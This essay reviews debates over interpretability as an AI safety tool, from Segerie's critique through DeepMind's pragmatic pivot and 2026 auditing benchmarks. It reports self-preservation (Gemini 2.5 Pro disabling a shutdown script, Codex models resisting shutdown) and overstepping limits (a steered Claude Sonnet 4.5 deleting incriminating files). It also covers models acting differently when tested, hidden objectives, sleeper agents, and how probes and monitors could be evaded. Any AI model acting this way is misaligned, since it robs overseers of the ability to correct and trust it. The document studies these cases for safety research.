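Nanda's example of using interpretability to predict future systems was induction heads, whose abrupt appearance suggested that models can improve suddenly. Segerie pointed out that researchers did not need interpretability to discover the sudden improvement. They measured the model's loss throughout training and tested whether it could copy a random series of tokens, the units of text a model processes. Researchers then used interpretability to show that the improvement coincided with the appearance of induction heads. They also observed grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, before they explained it.

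Segerie was right about these examples, but a poor record does not show that prediction is impossible. As one commenter noted, nobody had claimed that the methods of 2023 could predict future systems. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues more generally that a plausible story is enough to counter a blanket criticism. Researchers still have to decide whether interpretability is the best use of their time.

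Richard Ngo replied that Segerie was using "very much the wrong type of reasoning" for novel science, because breakthroughs create uses that are hard to imagine in advance. Nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding it, and Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this alone was enough to recommend it.

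Segerie answered that people could defend any research direction in the same way. Ngo then said that a promising field has deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality, and that he thought interpretability had all three. This is a better argument than the one from electricity because these criteria rule some fields out. But it supports interpretability as a science, which could succeed without making AI safe in time. Another commenter compared interpretability to the study of superconductors, saying that engineers can make progress on designing one that is cheap to produce without solving the separate, hard problem of explaining how they work.

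Shah replied that interpretability at DeepMind was mainly a bet on new abilities that alignment methods could build on. In AI safety via debate, for example, each debater could criticise what its opponent was internally "thinking about" as well as what it said. Researchers could look for the fact a model's answer depends on, then design a situation that changes this fact without changing the right answer. After an early accident, they could find out whether the cause was deception, a flawed objective or missing knowledge.

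Shah did not try to plan each day's work backwards from these uses, but he did want researchers to try interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because they would fail if they had misunderstood the model. This also answers part of Segerie's complaint that interpretability is meant to serve too many aims at once and that it would be better to pursue each one directly, since a general tool can serve several aims, though each use needs its own test.

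### Possible harms and the number of junior researchers

Segerie also argued that interpretability could do harm, because companies could use its findings to build more capable models. He thought this would be easier than using them for safety, since progress in capabilities is easier to measure. There was already some evidence that interpretability findings could improve capabilities. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford reply to sceptics, credits the discovery of induction heads with better designs for state space models, an alternative to the usual architecture of language models, though the page presents this as a success for interpretability.

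He also worried that interpretability would create false confidence. Some methods highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relies on, and he cited a test that had found most of them misleading. People who trust such explanations may deploy a system they should have held back, and companies can use interpretability research to make themselves look responsible.

Shah noted that much of this applies to any technique for building aligned models, since such techniques can also help capabilities and a model under training pressure may learn to trick them. He suggested that an honest title would have been "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie largely accepted this. He thought most alignment work was less important than governance, and had chosen interpretability as a narrow target on which to practice his writing. The harms therefore need to be weighed against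 the benefits, but on their own they refute none of the nineteen arguments. False confidence is a special danger for auditing, though, because auditing is meant to tell people when they can be confident.

Segerie's complaint about the number of people in the field was easier to check. At the end of the June 2023 run of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably giving the subject too much weight.

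The organiser of that ARENA run objected that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that interpretability did not necessarily take people from other safety research. He had chosen it over a career in finance, for example. But he conceded that the course might have focused on it too much. The figures are a good reason for the next student to consider another subject, but they are not evidence for or against any of Nanda's arguments.

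### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Segerie was particularly doubtful about microscope AI (15), or learning from a model without deploying it. He thought interpretability had been mostly useless for discovering new facts about the world. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that taught itself chess without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had found many human chess concepts inside it but, Segerie pointed out, gained no fundamental new insights.

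Two months after his post, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reported that they had found new concepts in AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along worse ones. They represented a concept as a direction v in this activity, and looked for the simplest direction that satisfied

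v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. "Simplest" meant the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries of v at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested that version on new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They counted a concept as new if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

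The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the results for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

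| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which weakens the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster given this puzzle had played a more natural bishop move.

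Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, because the sample is small and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in random positions would have helped test for this. The researchers made such a comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters.

The study nevertheless weakens Segerie's claim that people cannot learn anything new this way. It gives less support to microscope AI as a safety plan. The researchers chose the lessons by looking inside the network, but the grandmasters learned by studying AlphaZero's play. AlphaZero is also an agent, and the plan was to avoid using agents.

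### What Segerie and Nanda concluded

Around the start of 2025, Segerie reviewed his post claim by claim. He had become more hopeful that interpretability could make progress, mainly because sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected. These tools rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. He thought that calling audits for deception "out of reach" was a little too strong, and that he had undervalued the scientific understanding of models. He mostly withdrew the claim about capabilities, since interpretability had not significantly boosted them.

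He was still unsure about enumerative safety. Sparse autoencoders captured only about 65 per cent of the variation in a model's activity, so a model rebuilt from their features would perform very poorly. He also expected sparse autoencoders to miss deception in a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger, if researchers trained them on text without the trigger. On microscope AI, he accepted that the chess study was impressive, but expected future general-purpose systems to teach people such concepts directly.

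His view of priorities did not change. He could not name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat more classical methods at a practical goal on a realistic task, although he mentioned one company's claim to have done so. He thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had reduced risk much more by publishing safety policies and testing their models than by doing interpretability.

On 31 December 2023, Nanda wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's responses. Ngo had defended interpretability as basic science, and Shah had defended it as a source of new methods whose best uses were hard to predict. Neither had defended the nineteen arguments individually.

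## What later evidence showed and how Nanda changed his view

In 2022 Nanda was unusually hopeful about auditing a finished model for deception. By May 2025, when he led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, he no longer expected such audits to be reliable. He argued that current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, would not produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, and said he used to think interpretability could.

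### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

Nanda was responding to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei argued that many of AI's risks arise because nobody can see what a model is doing. He compared questioning a deceptive model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the model will give misleading answers. He also argued that the debate about risk is stuck for lack of evidence. Nobody can catch a model in the middle of a deceitful thought, and the theoretical arguments convince some people but strike others as laughable.

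Amodei's long-term aim was a "brain scan" for AI models that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, scanning a model, treating it and scanning it again.

Amodei had some grounds for optimism. Anthropic's researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and had begun to trace circuits. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. Amodei acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts and that his researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand. He would still bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably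 detect most model problems" by 2027.

He worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tool was ready. He therefore wanted more researchers in the field and rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He also wanted export controls on chips, so that democracies could use part of their lead to work on interpretability.

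### Why Nanda no longer expected reliability

Nanda agreed that a clever deceiver's behaviour is weak evidence of its goals, but he complained that people who make this point rarely hold interpretability to the same standard. He first took Amodei to be calling interpretability the only reliable path, then corrected his post because Amodei's essay doesn't go that far. Nanda gave six reasons for doubting that interpretability would reach high reliability, by which he meant roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

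Existing tools miss things, partly because superposition spreads features across many neurons. Researchers cannot measure how much they have missed, since they have no ground truth for what a network is computing. Models also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of odd heuristics and special cases. Nanda guessed that deception would be part of the clean structure, but he couldn't be sure.

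His fourth reason was the difficulty of proving a negative, which Segerie had also raised in 2023. Nobody knows whether understanding 90 per cent of a model, or even 99.99 per cent, would be enough to rule out deception. Scale was another problem, because most of the best results came from toy models or outdated language models. Extending them would probably take a lot of AI labour, which brings its own errors. A capable model might also learn to organise its computations so that interpretability tools cannot read them.

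Nanda was not very confident in this forecast. He thought a huge number of AIs doing research might well exist before superintelligence does, and he felt unable to predict what they might discover.

He still saw three uses for interpretability. The first was a layer of monitoring with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property. A probe takes very little compute to run and can trigger a more compute-intensive check when it flags something suspicious. It can help even if it is less accurate than the other check. Suppose that a monitor reading the chain of thought misses 20 per cent of harmful actions and a probe misses 50 per cent (invented numbers). If their misses are independent and either can raise the alarm, together they miss 10 per cent. But the probe doesn't improve detection if it misses every harmful action that the other monitor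 misses.

The second use was to improve black-box tests, which rely only on a model's inputs and outputs. Nanda suggested, for instance, altering a model's internal activity so that it no longer acts as though it is being tested. The third was to investigate strange behaviour, such as a model putting security flaws into important code. Interpretability could suggest explanations, which researchers would then check by other means.

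Nanda discussed the change with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025. The podcast's summary describes him as moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In the interview, Nanda said the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

### A hidden objective and a test that stopped working

Three pieces of evidence from 2025 show how much researchers could do with partial understanding of models. One was an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They gave a model a hidden objective through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, and asked teams to find it. Amodei reported that several teams succeeded and that some made good use of interpretability tools.

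The teams only needed enough clues to identify one objective, not to explain the whole model. They also knew there was something to find, so the game did not test whether an audit can show that a model has no hidden objective. It is also unclear how much interpretability contributed. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that the teams had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". Ordinary semantic search, which looks for passages by meaning, proved to be a good baseline. A company auditing its own model also has the training data, but if the model acquired a bad goal by accident, there may be no document that describes it.

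The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took place shortly before Anthropic released the model. In 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, the model took no misaligned actions, but in over 80 per cent of the scenarios it wrote that it might be in a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on detecting that it was being tested.

Anthropic's researchers looked for steering vectors that represented this awareness. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to change the model's behaviour. They made four from pairs of prompts. For example, they took the activity produced by a sentence describing an AI undergoing testing and subtracted the activity produced by a similar sentence about an AI talking to a user. They took ten more from sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content". Then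 they subtracted each vector while the model worked through the scenarios.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that all the vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of the scenarios. In one scenario, the model deleted files that incriminated it, which it had refused to do without steering. Subtracting ten random features of the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the effect was not simply caused by disturbing the model.

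The finding did not hold in every test. Steering raised misaligned actions from zero to a few per cent in a test of whether the model would sabotage research, but they stayed at zero in a test involving financial crimes. Even at its worst, the new model did slightly better than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the 100 scenarios without steering. Anthropic concluded that the new model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that it had also really improved. The researchers could not rule out that the vectors contained something related to ethics as well as test awareness, though the prompts never mentioned good or bad behaviour.

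This is the best example of Nanda's second use. According to Google DeepMind, the most effective vector came from a single pair of prompts, and Anthropic's researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. That was enough to show that a score of zero was misleading, but not to establish the true rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use.

### Simple probes beat sparse autoencoders

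The other evidence came from Nanda's own team, which had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, wanted to know whether these tools could beat simpler methods at a practical task. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They reasoned that a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar requests.

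They trained probes on the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with new jailbreaks. Some examples looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters. An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one.

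Probes that used a single sparse autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoders' reconstructions than on the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoders lost relevant information.

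Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers clean up the data. One feature that separated the two groups well seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples turned out to contain questions. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, another paper Nanda co-wrote, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

Researchers can therefore monitor a model with almost no understanding of it, as long as they have labelled examples of what they want to detect, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal does not have. Nanda's team still thought sparse autoencoders were useful for suggesting things nobody had thought to look for, but stopped prioritising them. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that results from one task were not conclusive, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They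 were more troubled that, after so much investment, it was hard to find convincing cases where sparse autoencoders outperformed other methods.

### The pivot to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, and described a new way to choose projects. Researchers start with a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that would help make AGI safe. They then pick a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal, and try the simplest methods first.

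For example, a team that wants to evaluate future models might aim to stop models from acting differently when tested. Its proxy task would be to suppress that behaviour in a current model and check that the intervention has no misleading side effects. The researchers would try prompts, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought before developing more complicated methods.

The team had learned this partly from its work on sparse autoencoders. It had tracked how accurately they reproduced a model's activity without knowing how accurate they needed to be for any particular purpose. In hindsight, the team thought proxy tasks would have shown the autoencoders' limits much sooner.

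Researchers also explained an apparent case of self-preservation without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when given the same instruction.

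Nanda had once preferred keeping several arguments in mind to planning backwards from a specific theory of change, but his team now recommended such planning for focused projects. It also allowed curiosity-driven projects, but wanted researchers to check after a set time, ideally two weeks, whether they had found anything they could confirm with an objective task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda said that most research directions are not fruitful, so researchers need something that helps them "fail fast".

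In a companion post, Google DeepMind researchers favour three theories of change. The first, which they call the science of misalignment, is to find out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused. The second is to help other safety work, for instance by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested or showing researchers what a safety technique has changed in a model. The third is to prevent seriously harmful actions by models that may be misaligned, using probes that need little compute and investigating more closely whatever the probes flag.

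All three avoid having to prove a negative. The companion post describes the aim as gathering evidence about a particular incident rather than proving that a model is aligned. According to the post, this is an easier problem, and it leaves open what to do about a model that seems aligned but might be deceiving everyone.

### What the critics said

Richard Ngo was sceptical of the pivot. He repeated his 2023 argument that researchers can rarely foresee the uses of an important breakthrough, this time citing Newton and Darwin. He added that planning for useful results within ten years could steer researchers away from such discoveries.

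The team had anticipated this objection and thought it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do, but agreed that part of the field should do it. They argued that curiosity-driven work was already over-represented because so many researchers enjoy it, and that a two-week limit was meant to make researchers reconsider, not necessarily give up.

The team's favourite example gives Ngo some support. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic began the Sonnet 4.5 steering work by wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Google DeepMind reported that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful for finding one. It replied that Lindsey's group has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover, so most researchers should be more cautious about following the group's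 example.

Rohin Shah, who also replied to Ngo, thought that most progress comes from incremental work and that such work could substantially reduce the risk. It might even prevent a catastrophe without anyone knowing beforehand that it would. Ngo wanted research that, if it succeeded, would let people know this in advance. Much of their disagreement is about whether that knowledge is worth pursuing when it may be unattainable.

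A related objection is that only ambitious interpretability could ever provide a guarantee. A commenter on Nanda's May post suggested that someone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest without having to search for it. But the explanations would have to be good enough to replace the model, and another commenter knew of none that accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the small part of a model it described. Nanda's team did not rule out success with more time, and wanted ambitious work to continue as "one bet among several", judged by what it enables people to do.

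The team warned that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. One commenter had a similar worry about tests on real models. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the start of a model's answer and letting it continue, but future models may learn to detect this technique. The commenter therefore wanted more tests on models trained to have the awareness expected of future ones. Google DeepMind accepted such models for testing a specific property but thought them too artificial for open-ended exploration.

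*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the more basic objection that a tool can improve a score without improving anyone's understanding of the model. Its example is tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, which may produce a convincing description of a thought the model never had. Such an error matters much more if people treat the description as evidence that the model is safe than if they only use it as a lead to check by other means.

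### AI auditors in 2026

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested both interpretability tools and AI systems that use them for auditing. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. They taught the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

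With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. That tool and the next two best were all black-box methods, which don't use the target's internals.

Interpretability tools helped on some of the easier targets. Average success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools made little difference on models trained with example conversations. A steering vector meant to make the models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not always help the agent, which sometimes neglected them, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw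 the right conclusion.

These results concern planted behaviours and one fairly small model as the auditor, so a more capable agent might get more out of the same tools. They still support Segerie's demand that interpretability be compared with prompting, and they are evidence against the idea that access to a model's internals automatically gives auditors an advantage.

Activation oracles, language models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it, were among the interpretability tools that did best. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Nanda, tried to fix the oracles' tendency to give vague or invented answers. They made the oracles considerably more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language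 Model*, Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on models hiding a secret word, and the oracles were right in 17 to 65 per cent of cases. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present, so an auditor cannot assume that an unreported concept is absent.

In November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, listed pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six approaches in the field. They thought it was still unclear whether current mechanistic methods were good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

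### Using internals during training

In 2022, Nanda's group debated whether training a model against an interpretability tool would remove deception or hide it. By December 2025, his team was calling the use of a model's internals in training an "emerging, exciting area", but the methods it had in mind do not reward a model for satisfying a detector.

During fine-tuning, one method, CAFT, removes the parts of a model's activity that represent an unwanted concept, so the model has to learn the task some other way. Researchers have used it to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted concept during training, so that the model has less need to learn it, and removes it afterwards.

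Google DeepMind warned that all of these methods will fail under enough training pressure. It was most hopeful about cases where a model could learn either of two solutions and needed only a modest push towards the better one. Even then, researchers would have to show that the method worked better than simply improving the training data, and well enough to persuade a company to change how it trains its models.
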